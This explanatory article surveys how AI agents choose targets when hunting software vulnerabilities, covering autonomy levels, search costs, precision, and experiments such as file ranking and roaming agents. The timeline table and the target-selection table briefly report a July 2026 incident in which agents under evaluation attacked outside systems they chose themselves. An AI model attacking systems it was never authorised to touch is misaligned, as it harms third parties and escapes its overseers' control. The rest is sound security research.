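# Human-directed and autonomous target selection in AI-assisted bug hunting

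## How a bug hunt works and where its choices lie

Bug hunting is the search for security flaws in software, whether by its maintainers, outside researchers or attackers. For decades they read code and ran tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program random input until it crashes. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this work. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed the published evidence and concluded that by November 2026 such systems could find, prove and repair flaws in real software without human help, once they had a target.

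Target selection means choosing the software, the part of its code to search, and the kind of flaw to look for. A person or a model can make these choices, or the two can share them.

### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to make it do something its owner forbids. A login page that lets anyone in with a blank password has a vulnerability, while a misspelt menu is only a bug. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* defines the term more broadly to include careless configuration and unexpected interactions between systems. (CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps people who find flaws work with software makers.) Most hunts with language models focus on flaws in the code itself.

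A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about when someone finds it, though usage varies and CERT/CC avoids the term in its own guidance. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that zero-days are especially useful for testing a model because nobody had found them before, so the model cannot be reproducing them from its training data, as it might with an old, published flaw.

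Many companies run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports of vulnerabilities. The company decides which products qualify and which kinds of flaw it will pay for, so it already influences where people look.

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model that plans its own steps and runs tools over many turns. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes the current state, picks an action such as opening a file or running a test, carries it out, and reasons about the result before picking the next action.

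The harness is the program around the model that makes this loop possible by giving the model code, tools, instructions and checks. Some writers call it a scaffold, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for the part that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the instructions and tools the model works from. The wider sense of "harness" is more useful here, because much of the target selection can happen in the harness and go unnoticed. For example, an instruction that names a directory is easy to overlook when describing what "the model" found. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the general point that any test of an agent tests the model and the harness together.

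### One hunt from start to finish

An invented example is a file-sharing server that offices use to exchange documents over the internet. It has 80,000 lines of C code in about 2,000 functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job. In C, programmers manage the computer's memory by hand and sometimes get it wrong.

The hunter first chooses the project, mostly for reasons unrelated to its code. A researcher who wants to protect the public might pick the server because thousands of offices run it, and a bounty hunter might pick it because its maker pays well. An attacker picks it because the intended victim uses it.

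The next choice is the code region, the part of the project to search. It can be a subsystem, a directory, a file or a single function. Our hunter chooses the login handler, the code that receives a username and password and decides whether to let the person in. Anyone on the internet can send data to it without logging in, so a flaw there would be serious. The code that stores the colours of the settings page is a much less promising target. But the login handler is also an obvious place to look, so earlier hunters have probably searched it.

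After choosing a region, the hunter needs a hypothesis, which is a testable guess about what kind of flaw may exist there and how it could arise. "The login code may be unsafe" is too vague to test. "A long username could overrun the memory set aside for it" is a hypothesis, and so is "a login stays valid after the user changes the password". To test the username hypothesis, the hunter follows lengths and copies of data through the code, whereas testing the password hypothesis in the same code means following the records of who has logged in, and the hunter can ignore memory.

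Suppose the hunter picks the username. The handler checks the length but then converts the name to another character encoding, in which some characters take up more space. This is a lead, an observation that suggests a flaw but does not prove one. The hunter now has to check whether the code that copies the name uses the old length or the new one, and whether an earlier function rejects such characters. Many leads fail at this point, often because of a safeguard in a file the hunter had not opened. Other leads point to code outside the region. For example, the upload code might call the same conversion function, and the hunter then has to decide whether to pursue that or finish with the login handler first. Hunters make small decisions like this throughout a hunt.

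If the hunter can't rule out the lead, they try to prove the flaw is real by running a copy of the server on an isolated machine and showing that the bad behaviour occurs.

The last step is to report the flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, the hunter tells the maintainers privately and gives them a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to release a fix before the details become public. In a good report, the hunter explains where the flaw is, how it works, what an attacker could gain and how to reproduce it. The maintainers then judge the report and write and release a patch, which the offices that run the server have to install.

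### What counts as proof

Memory flaws have an unusually good test: a memory checker, which watches a program as it runs and stops it when it touches memory it should not. The best known is AddressSanitizer. According to LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, the tool adds checks to a program when a developer builds it, catches errors such as writing past the end of a block of memory or using a block after the program has released it, and typically halves the program's speed. If our hunter sends the long username and AddressSanitizer halts the server with a report of a write past the end of a block, that confirms the memory error. Carlini and colleagues say they concentrated on memory flaws partly because the checker separates real errors from imagined ones without debate.

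A real crash is not always a vulnerability. An agent might write a small test program that crashes the conversion function by giving it a name the login handler would never have passed on, but no attacker could cause that crash from outside.

The other hypothesis is that logins stay valid after a password change. A memory checker would never detect this bug, because nothing crashes. The hunter has to demonstrate it by logging in, changing the password, and showing that the old login still opens files. Even then, the maintainers may reply that the behavior is intended and documented. So the strongest proof is confirmation by someone who knows what the software is supposed to do. Lbath and colleagues count a discovery as correct only when the maintainer, the vendor or an independent check confirms it.

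A report of a flaw that turns out not to exist, or not to be a vulnerability, is a false positive. Two fractions describe how well a hunter or a system does:

- precision = real flaws reported ÷ all flaws reported
- recall = real flaws reported ÷ all flaws that exist in the code

Precision is easier to measure than recall because someone can check every report. Lbath and colleagues found that precision varies widely. The maintainers of curl, a popular tool for transferring data, could confirm about 5% of the reports they received in 2025, while at wolfSSL, an encryption library, the confirmed share reached 97%. Nobody has a list of the undiscovered flaws in a real program, so researchers can calculate recall only for code whose flaws they already know, usually because they planted them or collected them from old reports.

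### Why the choice of target matters

A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are fragments of words. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of 1 million tokens, and Google's *Long context* equates 1 million tokens with about 50,000 lines of code. Even our modest file server is too large to fit. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, has 31.4 million lines of code in version 7.4, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). That would fill the window about 630 times.

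Reading the whole kernel once would cost only roughly $5,000 at $8 per million input tokens, the price in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. But a single pass is a poor way to find a subtle flaw. In the file server, the length check and the conversion function may sit in different files, and only a reader with both in view can see that they clash. To compare every part of the kernel with every other part, one could cut it into 1,257 pieces of 25,000 lines and read them two to a context window. That makes about 789,000 pairs, and reading them all would cost over $6 million and still miss any flaw that depends on three pieces. Instead, both people and agents choose which files to open based on what looks relevant.

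Failed runs add to the cost of a hunt. An agent's work varies from run to run, so one unsuccessful run on a function does not show that the function is free of flaws. Suppose each run aimed at the flawed function has an independent one in ten chance of finding the flaw. The chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds is then 1 − 0.9^*k*, or 65% for ten runs and 88% for twenty. Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost them under $20,000, or at most about $20 a run. At $20 a run, a hunter who knows the right function pays $400 for twenty runs, while one who has no idea pays $800,000 for twenty runs on each of 2,000 functions, or 40,000 runs in all. Carlini and colleagues also warn against quoting only the cost of the successful run. The run that found their most serious OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but no one could have known beforehand which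 run would succeed.

Then people have to check the results. Because flaws are rare, most of the functions an agent flags can be false alarms even if it wrongly flags only a small share of the sound ones. Suppose that eight of the server's 2,000 functions contain a vulnerability, and that an agent flags three in four of the flawed functions and 2% of the sound ones. The table compares a search of the whole server with a search of the 104 functions closest to the network, which are assumed to contain half of the flaws.

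| | Whole server | 104 functions near the network |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed functions in the area searched | 8 | 4 |
| Real flaws flagged | 6 | 3 |
| False positives | about 40 | 2 |
| Precision | 13% | 60% |
| Recall, out of all 8 | 75% | 38% |

The agent is equally skilled in both columns. If a person needs an hour to check each flag, searching the whole server takes nearly eight hours of checking per real flaw, and the narrow search takes less than two. But the narrow search misses five of the eight flaws, while the wide one misses two. Choosing well saves a lot of labour, but any choice leaves some code unsearched. If the 104 chosen functions had held no flaws, all the checking would have been wasted.

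Time to check bug reports is scarce. Anthropic pays outside security contractors to examine reports by hand before maintainers see them. Maintainers who receive unfiltered reports have to do that work themselves. In March 2026 Google complained of "hallucinated" bugs, which a model describes but the code does not contain, and of real bugs too minor to matter (Keverenge, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, 2026). In early October it temporarily stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities in the bug bounty for its open-source software, because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026).

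People and agents have different strengths in making these choices, so the best arrangement for choosing a project may not be the best one for choosing a hypothesis. A person may know which servers hospitals depend on, or remember that the same programmer made a similar mistake five years ago. An agent can read thousands of functions in a morning and doesn't share the person's bias toward particular kinds of bug.

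What a discovery shows about the model depends on which choices a person made. Suppose an agent finds the username flaw after a researcher types "find a vulnerability in this server". If the researcher had instead typed "check whether character conversion can make a username too long for its memory", the crash and the report to the maintainers would be the same, but the researcher would already have done much of the hunting. Real instructions often fall between these two. The instruction that *Antiproof* (2026) prints for its comparison agents asks for all the vulnerabilities in one file, with a blank for the file's name. Whoever or whatever fills in that blank contributes to the discovery, so a headline that credits the model alone is incomplete.

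## What makes target selection human-directed or autonomous

Writers on AI use "autonomous" in several senses. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such definitions, sorts existing scales by whether they grade the agent's performance, the agent's role, or the role that the user keeps. The most useful scale for bug hunting is from Lbath and colleagues, who grade the part of the work that remains with a person and have rated the published results since 2024. Their scale works well for whole tasks but is coarser for target selection, because only its top level deals with who chose the target.

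### The levels from A0 to A5

Lbath and colleagues took the structure from the car industry's levels of driving automation, which define each level by what the driver still has to do. They rate four tasks separately: discovering a vulnerability, proving it is real, patching it, and checking the patch. They define discovery as reporting weaknesses that turn out to be real vulnerabilities, "without being pointed to a candidate".

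At A0 the system contributes nothing to the task. At A1 it advises a person who performs every action. In the file-server example, the hunter might ask a chatbot how changing the character encoding can lengthen a username, and then read the login handler without its help. At A2 the system carries out specific steps that a person sets, such as writing a small program that feeds random usernames to the handler.

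From A3 upward, the system plans and runs the task itself, but at A3 a person still prepares each target or steps in when the agent gets stuck. This help often takes no insight into the flaw, as when someone gets the file server to compile or installs a library the agent failed to find. But A3 also covers help that gives away most of the answer, such as telling a stuck agent to read the character conversion function.

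At A4, the agent completes the task on a given target without any human intervention. Someone hands over the file server and later receives a report. That person has still chosen the server, and may have chosen much more.

To reach A5, an agent must also choose its own targets, work across many of them over long periods, and recover from its own failures. An agent that picked promising projects but needed help to compile them would not qualify. Lbath and colleagues do not rate target selection as a separate task, because they assess only tasks whose individual results someone can check. A maintainer can confirm a flaw, but nobody can confirm in the same way that a project was the right one to search.

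### Correctness and the people who check

An agent that runs unattended and reports nonsense has achieved little, so every rating also carries a correctness grade. The grade is a measure of precision:

- C0: most results do not hold up.
- C1, "capable": most results hold up, though each still needs checking.
- C2, "expert": results hold up as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten where nobody has published an expert rate.
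- C3: expert precision on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years.

An A level counts only if the agent also reaches at least C1. An agent that chose its own targets from across the internet but was wrong about most of them would therefore not be rated A5. Only C3 depends on where the agent searched, so an agent can reach C2 on neglected code full of obvious mistakes.

Checking the results afterwards does not lower the level of autonomy, since Lbath and colleagues use that check to measure correctness. Suppose an agent searches the file server alone and sends 20 reports, and a contractor rejects four. The contractor has shown that the agent's precision is 80%, but did not influence which functions it read. Sending a rejected report back with advice to try the upload code would be intervention.

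Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, takes the opposite view. He rates systems from Level 0 to Level 5 by which of four jobs they do alone: planning, scanning, exploiting and mitigating. He holds that anyone who can veto a result, even in a later review, is part of the system, which therefore cannot be Level 5. He worries that a company that buys an "autonomous" tool may cut back oversight that the tool still needs. That is a sound reason to tell buyers about the reviewers, but a reviewer who only accepts or rejects finished reports has not selected a target, so the rule that Lbath and colleagues use is better for determining who chose the target.

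Review before delivery can still distort the correctness grade. The earliest A4 rating for discovery belongs to XBOW, a website-testing agent made by the company of the same name. In June 2025 it led the US ranking on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Lbath and colleagues give it C1 because the companies that received its reports judged 72% of the 886 closed reports genuine. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* says its staff reviewed the findings before submission to comply with HackerOne's rules on automated tools. If they withheld any false findings, the 72% reflects the reviewers' work as well as the agent's.

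The breakdown of those 886 reports also shows how little precision reveals about the choice of target. The companies had resolved 130 and accepted another 303. They had marked 208 as duplicates, 209 as merely informative and 36 as not applicable. The 72% precision counts duplicates as genuine, which is fair, since a duplicate is a real flaw that someone else reported first. But this means other hunters had already reported nearly a third of the agent's 641 genuine findings. A better choice of targets might have avoided some of that wasted work without changing the precision.

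### How reliable the ratings are

Lbath and colleagues collected 53,057 sources, ranging from academic papers to company reports and forum posts, and had language models do most of the reading. The models marked 9,859 sources as relevant and read in full the 1,100 most likely to affect the results. They had to support each value with a quotation, and a script found 99.6% of the quotations word for word in the sources. This check helps catch invented quotations, but it doesn't test whether a real quotation supports the value.

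The ratings form a map of 16 cells, one for each combination of the four tasks and four tiers of access. The tiers are systems available only inside the laboratory that built them, systems available to selected partners, systems available to anyone who signs up, and open weights, which anyone can download and run. Each dated rating within a cell is called a step.

Two of the authors scored the 16 most recent cells and agreed with the models on the autonomy level of only 10, or 63%. They then stated their scoring preferences more precisely. For example, they added a rule that anecdotal evidence, such as a small sample, needs support from elsewhere before it can set a level. After the models rescored the whole map, the authors agreed with them on the highest level in 15 of the 16 cells and on the level of 107 of the 119 steps they kept. Some of this improvement was inevitable because the new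 rules came from the authors' own judgements, and because the authors were now reviewing existing ratings instead of scoring from scratch.

The two authors agreed with each other on 88% of the steps that both rated. Some agreement would occur by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two raters' kappa was 0.83, which implies that they would have agreed on roughly 30% of the steps by chance alone. This high score suggests that people who know the rules can apply them consistently. But both raters had helped write the rules, and outsiders might agree less often.

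Of the 128 dated steps in the finished map, 85 rest on direct evidence from real software, 35 come from benchmarks (standard tests on prepared targets), and eight are inferences from one model to another. Even perfect agreement among readers could not make up for information missing from the sources. If a company's announcement omits that a researcher named the directory to search, every careful reader will rate the hunt as more autonomous than it was.

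### Where discovery stood in November 2026

The table shows when discovery first reached each rating in any system, based on direct evidence. It leaves out a few intermediate steps.

| First shown | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | A2, C1 | Models perform single steps in processes that people designed |
| October 2024 | A3, C1 | Agents that plan the whole task find zero-days |
| May 2025 | A3, C2 | Maintainers confirm or fix 94% of the bugs reported by an agent called RepoAudit |
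| June 2025 | A4, C1 | Companies judge 72% of XBOW's closed reports genuine |
| August 2025 | A4, C2 | 97% of the zero-days reported by a system for Android apps hold up |
| May 2026 | A4, C3 | Independent firms confirm 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings by Claude Mythos Preview |
| July 2026 | A5, C1 | Agents under evaluation at OpenAI attack outside systems that they chose themselves |

The June 2025 date is the weakest because it rests on the company's own account of reports its staff had reviewed. Without it, Lbath and colleagues would date A4 from August 2025, which would change the overall account very little.

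By 7 November 2026, agents at every tier of access had reached A4 with expert precision. Systems that anyone can sign up for reached it in May 2026. Open-weight models followed in October, when 94.5% of the reports from one harness running DeepSeek V4 Pro proved true. Only systems available to selected partners or inside laboratories had reached C3, and A5 had occurred only inside laboratories. A5 also came with a lower correctness grade than the best A4 results, so agents that chose their own targets had not yet matched the precision of agents given targets by people.

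### Four hunts that test the scale

The input to an A4 hunt is "a codebase, binary or service". That could be the whole Linux kernel or a small library, and the person who supplies it can add a lot of advice. Four ways of starting a hunt show how much the meaning of "a given target" can vary.

Suppose a person copies the login handler and the functions it calls into a prompt and asks a model to find flaws. In 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 model on Linux kernel code in roughly this way. Because a person has prepared the target by hand, the hunt can rank no higher than A3, and A2 fits better if the model only reads the text and answers. The excerpt is a large hint because it removes nearly all the irrelevant code and puts the length check and the conversion function side by side.

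In another kind of hunt, a person names a subsystem and a suspicion, then leaves the agent alone. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) describes a Linux flaw found this way. The operator prompt, text in which a person tells an automated scan where to look or what to suspect, contained a researcher's suspicion about how file data reaches the kernel's encryption code. The scan then ran for about an hour with no further help. Under a literal reading of the definitions, this looks like A4, since nobody intervened and the prompt named no specific flaw.

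A more detailed suspicion would have changed the task. An agent told that "character conversion can make a username too long for its memory" already has a candidate to check. It would be proving a vulnerability, which Lbath and colleagues rate separately from discovering one. Their framework therefore excludes the strongest hints from discovery, but it does not specify how closely a prompt can describe the flaw before the task no longer counts as discovery.

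People can also name only the project and leave the rest to the model. Carlini and colleagues did this with Mythos Preview, in a clear example of A4. The model ranked each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and separate agents then searched the files in order of rank. They report that almost all the vulnerabilities were found without human intervention after the first prompt.

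The last case is a loop that visits every file. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, essentially pointed the company's coding agent at the Linux source code and asked where the vulnerabilities were. It also includes a simplified version of his script, which lists all the files in the source tree and has the agent search each one for vulnerabilities. Because the script gave the agent one file at a time, the agent never had to decide where in the kernel to begin. Nobody intervened, and this case is also A4.

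The operator prompt, the ranking and the loop are therefore all at the same level, even though the person supplied a directory and a suspicion in one case and only a project in the other two. In the file-server example, knowing the right function reduced the search cost from $800,000 to $400, but both hunts could be A4.

### A person, prewritten code or the model

The loop is hard to place on any scale that divides the work between a human and an AI, because neither picked the file. Kettle (2026), in *Can AI do novel security research?*, had the same difficulty when building a system that invents attacks on websites. He concluded that "autonomous vs human is the wrong framing" and that designers should divide the work between the AI, code and people. He advises having the model handle almost everything at first, then moving jobs to ordinary code, which is faster and more accurate. In his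 own system, fixed code determined whether an attack had worked.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) includes a scale based on a similar idea, in which a system ranks higher as the model chooses more of the steps and actions and the programmer chooses fewer. Even at level 4, people decide which actions are available.

A simple way to tell whether code or the model selected the target is to imagine replacing the model with another one. Under Carlini's loop, the new model would receive the same files in the same order, because the code chose them. Under the Mythos Preview ranking, the model chose the region, so a new model might start somewhere else. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes a framework in which code can also select the targets, by running one task over many components of a project "like a for loop" with a prompt template that changes only in the details of each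 component.

People can direct target selection through code they write in advance. HackerOne lists hundreds of thousands of potential targets, far more than XBOW could test, so XBOW built a scoring system that ranked websites by signs such as login forms, the number of reachable pages and the technology behind them. The company used language models and some manual work to extract each bounty programme's rules, and grouped near-identical sites so that the agent would not test the same thing repeatedly. XBOW calls the agent "fully autonomous" and says that it "requires no human input". CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* reports that claim alongside the curation and scoring. The selection can be human-directed and the testing autonomous, because the agent worked alone on each site after people and their code had chosen it.

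The table below records who made each choice. Follow-up means deciding which leads to pursue after the hunt begins. Lbath and colleagues rated XBOW, Mythos Preview and the July 2026 incident, and the other levels come from applying their definitions.

| Hunt | Project | Region | Hypothesis | Follow-up | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpt cut out by a person | Person | Person | Model, unless the prompt names a kind of flaw | Person | A2 or A3 |
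| Copy Fail | Person | Person | Person for the suspicion, model for the specific flaw | Model | A4 |
| Loop over every Linux file | Person | Code | Model | Model | A4 |
| Mythos Preview ranking | Person | Model | Model | Model | A4 |
| XBOW on HackerOne | Code, with some manual work | Model | Model, within kinds of flaw that people favoured | Model | A4 |
| Kettle's system | Person | Code, which tries each idea on every site | Person for the type of attack, model for the variants | Mostly person | A4 for the loop alone, A3 with Kettle's follow-up |
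| July 2026 incident | Model | Model | Model | Model | A5 |

Some of these entries are simplifications. A person who chooses a project also narrows the likely hypotheses, since memory errors are a more likely target in a C program than in a website. A model that ranks files does so because someone instructed it to. Still, the table shows differences between hunts that the levels group together. The four hunts rated plainly A4 have four different patterns of choice, and the model did not pick the project in any of them.

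The terms "human-directed" and "autonomous" therefore describe particular choices more accurately than whole hunts. In Copy Fail, the choice of region was human-directed and the follow-up was autonomous. When code makes the choice, the right term depends on the question being asked. A loop that visits every file can count as autonomous if the question is whether an attack needs a skilled person at the keyboard, because the loop runs unattended, just as a model's decision does. But it gives no evidence of how well a model can judge where flaws are likely to be. Carlini's result is good evidence that an agent could find a serious flaw in the kernel once it had the right file open, which took only a few lines of script.

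## Choosing where in the code to look

Some bug hunters loop over every file, but most are more selective. A model that reads less irrelevant code is more likely to notice a flaw in the code it does read. However, it can't find flaws in code it never opens. The size of each effect depends on the model, and the balance between them has shifted since 2025.

### A short excerpt and a long one

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, May 2025) describes a test of OpenAI's o3 model on ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan had already found a use-after-free by hand in the ksmbd code that logs users in through the Kerberos authentication system, and he wanted to see whether o3 could find it too. In a use-after-free, a program keeps using a block of memory after releasing it. The model had no tools and could not open files, so it saw only the code he put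 in the prompt.

Heelan selected the code by a rule, because he wanted an excerpt that an automated system could have produced. ksmbd has a separate handler for each command that another computer can send it. He took the handler for "session setup", the command that logs a user in, and the functions it calls, to a depth of three. He added the code that receives each request, picks the handler and closes the connection. The excerpt came to about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens. He told the model to look for use-after-free flaws and ran the same prompt 100 times.

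o3 reported the Kerberos flaw in 8 runs. Heelan also lists 66 runs in which it reported no bug, and 28 false positives. These figures add up to 102, so either one of them is slightly wrong or he counted some runs twice. The slip is too small to matter for the comparison with his next test, in which he gave o3 the handlers for all the commands at once. That excerpt had about 12,000 lines, or 100,000 tokens, and o3 found the Kerberos flaw in only 1 run of 100. The input tokens per hit were:

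- short excerpt: 27,000 × 100 ÷ 8 ≈ 340,000
- long excerpt: 100,000 × 100 ÷ 1 = 10 million

The long excerpt therefore cost about 30 times as much per hit, because it was nearly four times as long and its success rate was an eighth as high. But that rate is uncertain because it is based on a single hit. If the true rate on the long excerpt were 5%, a result this bad would still occur about one time in 27, and the long excerpt would cost six times as much per hit.

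The comparison also overstates the advantage of the short excerpt, because Heelan knew which handler held the flaw and chose a depth of three calls because the flaw required it. A system without that knowledge would have to try every handler. The protocol that ksmbd implements has 19 commands, so if the other excerpts were about as long, a full sweep would use around 6.4 million tokens per hit on this flaw, which isn't much better than 10 million. Most of the reduction in tokens came from knowing where the flaw was rather than from cutting the code into smaller pieces.

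In another of the 100 runs on the long excerpt, o3 described a use-after-free that Heelan had not known about, in the handler for logging off. One connection could log a user off and release the user's record while a second connection in the same session was still using it. The short excerpt did not contain the logoff handler, so o3 could not have found this zero-day there. Checking the handlers one at a time might also have found it, but Heelan did not try that.

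Heelan also learned from the report that his proposed fix for the original flaw in the Kerberos code left the same gap open, because he had overlooked that two connections could share a session. But he estimated that the wider view produced about 50 false findings for every real one.

### Letting the model rank the files

By April 2026 agents could open files for themselves, so nobody had to paste the right code into a prompt. For their hunts with Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues reused the simple harness from their earlier bug hunts. People chose the project, and the model ranked its files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain bugs. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, because nothing in it could be vulnerable, while a file that reads raw data from the internet or checks who a user is might get a 5. One agent then started on each file, in order of rank. Finally,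 another agent read each bug report and judged whether the bug was real and interesting, which removed flaws that would affect almost nobody.

Carlini and colleagues gave each agent its own file partly to stop them from finding the same bug hundreds of times. Copies of one model with the same instructions tend to do the same thing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an exercise in which 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branches the same name. Without assigned files, 30 agents searching the file server might all begin with the login handler. Assigning files spreads them out even if the ranking is poor.

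An agent can open files other than the one it is assigned. In the file server, an agent that starts on the login handler could follow the username into the conversion function, even if the file with that function scored a 2. But some flaws are harder to reach this way. The upload code might call the same function through two intermediate files, and an agent with no reason to suspect the function might stop before it got there. If the budget runs out after the files scored 4 and 5, no agent will start from the file that contains the function.

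A ranking can also send agents to the obvious places that earlier bug hunters have already searched. This was less of a problem for Mythos Preview than one might expect. It found a 16-year-old flaw in one of the most obvious and heavily tested parts of the video software FFmpeg, the code for the popular H.264 video format.

Finding flaws in highly ranked files doesn't show that the other files are clean. To measure what the ranking missed, someone would have to search a sample of the files scored 1 and 2 as thoroughly as the highly ranked ones, or test the ranking on code with known flaws.

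### How much a ranking can lose

Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues (2026), in *Antaeus*, ran a test of the latter kind. They collected 35 C and C++ repositories, each with a known logic flaw that let someone either do or see something they shouldn't, and ran a separate search for each of these two kinds of flaw. A keyword filter first removed functions with no apparent connection to security. A model then ranked the rest, using only each function's opening line and the names of the functions it called. Across both searches, these two steps cut 186,859 candidates to 6,112, a 31-fold reduction, and kept all 35 flawed functions.

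Seven of the flaws became public after the models' training data ended, which rules out memorization for those seven. Still, 35 successes out of 35 are compatible with a ranking that misses as many as 8% of such flaws. The ranker was also told which kind of flaw to rank for, and a list made for access-control flaws may be a poor guide to memory errors.

Researchers can narrow the search much further in closed software. Bommarito (2026), in *Needles at Scale*, started with 7.2 million functions from a copy of Windows and argued that at this scale, choosing what to analyse limits the hunt more than the analysis itself. A cheap model rated each function's risk without reading the code, using a short summary of the function's name, its neighbours in the program, its distance from the nearest entry point, and whether it copied memory. Bommarito then kept only the functions that were rated high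 risk, that another program or machine could probably reach, and that called certain memory-handling functions. About 22,000 remained, or one in 330.

The model made two recurring errors near the top of the shortlist. It sometimes named a specific memory flaw in a function that, according to the summary, did not write to memory at all. It also marked functions as reachable from the network when they were more than 40 calls away from any entry point, apparently because they looked like code that parses data. Those errors waste a reader's time, but the filters could do more harm by removing flaws without anyone noticing. A function that keeps a login valid after a password change might use none of the listed memory functions, in which case it would never make the shortlist. The 1.7 million functions for which Microsoft publishes no name would also be missing, because the model never rated them.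 Bommarito leaves open whether the shortlist leads to more discoveries than an uninformed search.

People can also supply a ranking based on general experience. In *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (Kawakoya, Shioji and colleagues, 2026), an AI system studied the causes of about 170 past flaws while a human analyst set the questions and decided which patterns to keep. One result was a guide to where flaws cluster, sorted by the role of the file, the role of the function and the kind of data handled. A program can apply the guide without a language model.

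The guide was tested on 108 published flaws from a separate collection. With the same number of functions to inspect, it outperformed random order and rankings by function complexity or by the number of warnings from conventional scanning tools. The advantage was moderate to large, between 0.6 and 1.03 standard deviations. The test didn't compare the guide with a ranking by a frontier model, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview would have benefited from it.

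Kawakoya and colleagues then gave an agent the guide and a list of flaw patterns to suspect. The share of flaws for which the agent reported a relevant problem in the right function rose by 5.3 percentage points overall and by 15 points in files of 1,500 to 4,999 lines. They ran each arrangement only once, and the test combined advice about where to look with advice about what to look for.

### Assigned agents and roaming agents

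The most informative comparison of narrow and wide searches with a frontier model is Anthropic's, from August 2026. In one setup, Mythos Preview agents worked independently, each searching an assigned part of the core code of a set of open-source projects. In the other, 45 agents received the same prompt to find vulnerabilities in 15 projects and could choose where to look. Each had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum. These agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid.

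The assigned agents found 21 vulnerabilities and wrote 6.5 million tokens. The roaming agents found 266 and wrote 27 million. That is about 310,000 tokens per vulnerability for the assigned agents and 100,000 for the roaming ones. (These are tokens the models produced, while Heelan's figures count tokens the model read, so the two experiments can't be compared on cost.)

About half of the 266 vulnerabilities that the roaming agents found were outside the core code directories that the assigned agents were told to search. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two groups comparable in tokens used per vulnerability. Dividing all 27 million of the roaming agents' tokens by the roughly 133 vulnerabilities they found there gives about 200,000 tokens each, somewhat less than the assigned agents needed. This figure overstates what the roaming agents used in the core code, because it includes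 tokens they spent elsewhere.

Letting the agents choose where to look did not make them noticeably worse at finding vulnerabilities in the core directories, and it let them find over a hundred in code that the assignments had excluded. Assigning agents to core code was sensible because a serious flaw there would do the most damage, but flaws were at least as common in the rest of the code.

Roaming added much more to assignment than assignment added to roaming. Anthropic calls the two methods "largely complementary" because they had only 12 vulnerabilities in common, but those 12 were under 5% of the roaming agents' total and 57% of the assigned agents'. The roaming agents found 254 vulnerabilities that the assigned agents missed, while the assigned agents found only 9 that the roaming agents missed. The assigned agents used 6.5 million tokens, and at the rate the roaming agents were going,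 they would have found about 64 more vulnerabilities with the same number.

Those 9 are still interesting, because the roaming agents could have searched the same directories and had four times the tokens. They missed 43% of what the assigned agents found. The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many vulnerabilities the core code contains, by a method that ecologists use to count fish. If two searches are independent, then

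total ≈ (found by one search × found by the other) ÷ found by both

which gives 21 × 133 ÷ 12, or about 230. Together the two searches found about 142 of these, so perhaps 40% remained. The searches were not really independent, because a flaw that is easy for one Mythos Preview agent is probably easy for another. That inflates the overlap, so the true total is probably higher. Neither arrangement came close to exhausting the code.

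The experiment can't isolate the effect of scope because the arrangements differed in other ways. The roaming agents ran for much longer, but run length alone doesn't explain the gap. Anthropic reports that they found vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, which suggests they would have had about 64 after 6.5 million tokens, against 21 for the assigned agents. Communication might explain the difference, since agents with a forum can divide up the work and pass on what they learn. The roaming agents also built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of discovery. Assigned agents with the same forum and tools might have done as well within their directories. Isolating the effect of scope would require running both arrangements for the same number of tokens and varying only the freedom to choose a location.

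The model mattered too. When Claude Opus 4.8 agents roamed in the same way, they found 41 vulnerabilities.

### Other tests of a broad scope

Earlier models did less well when they had to choose where to look. Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* describes tests that the cloud-security company ran with Irregular, an AI security laboratory, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies built ten practice websites modelled on real incidents, each containing a flag, a secret string that an agent could reach only by breaking in. The agents solved nine of the ten when given one website at a time. When given the whole domain that hosted the websites, they solved fewer, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

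Wiz attributes the difference to how the agents spent their effort. They jumped from site to site, tried superficial checks and seldom followed a promising lead to the end, whereas a human tester narrowed the search as soon as something looked interesting. The agents given one website also had an advantage that real hunters lack, because every site they received contained a flaw. A hunter who goes through a company's websites one at a time also spends resources on sites without flaws.

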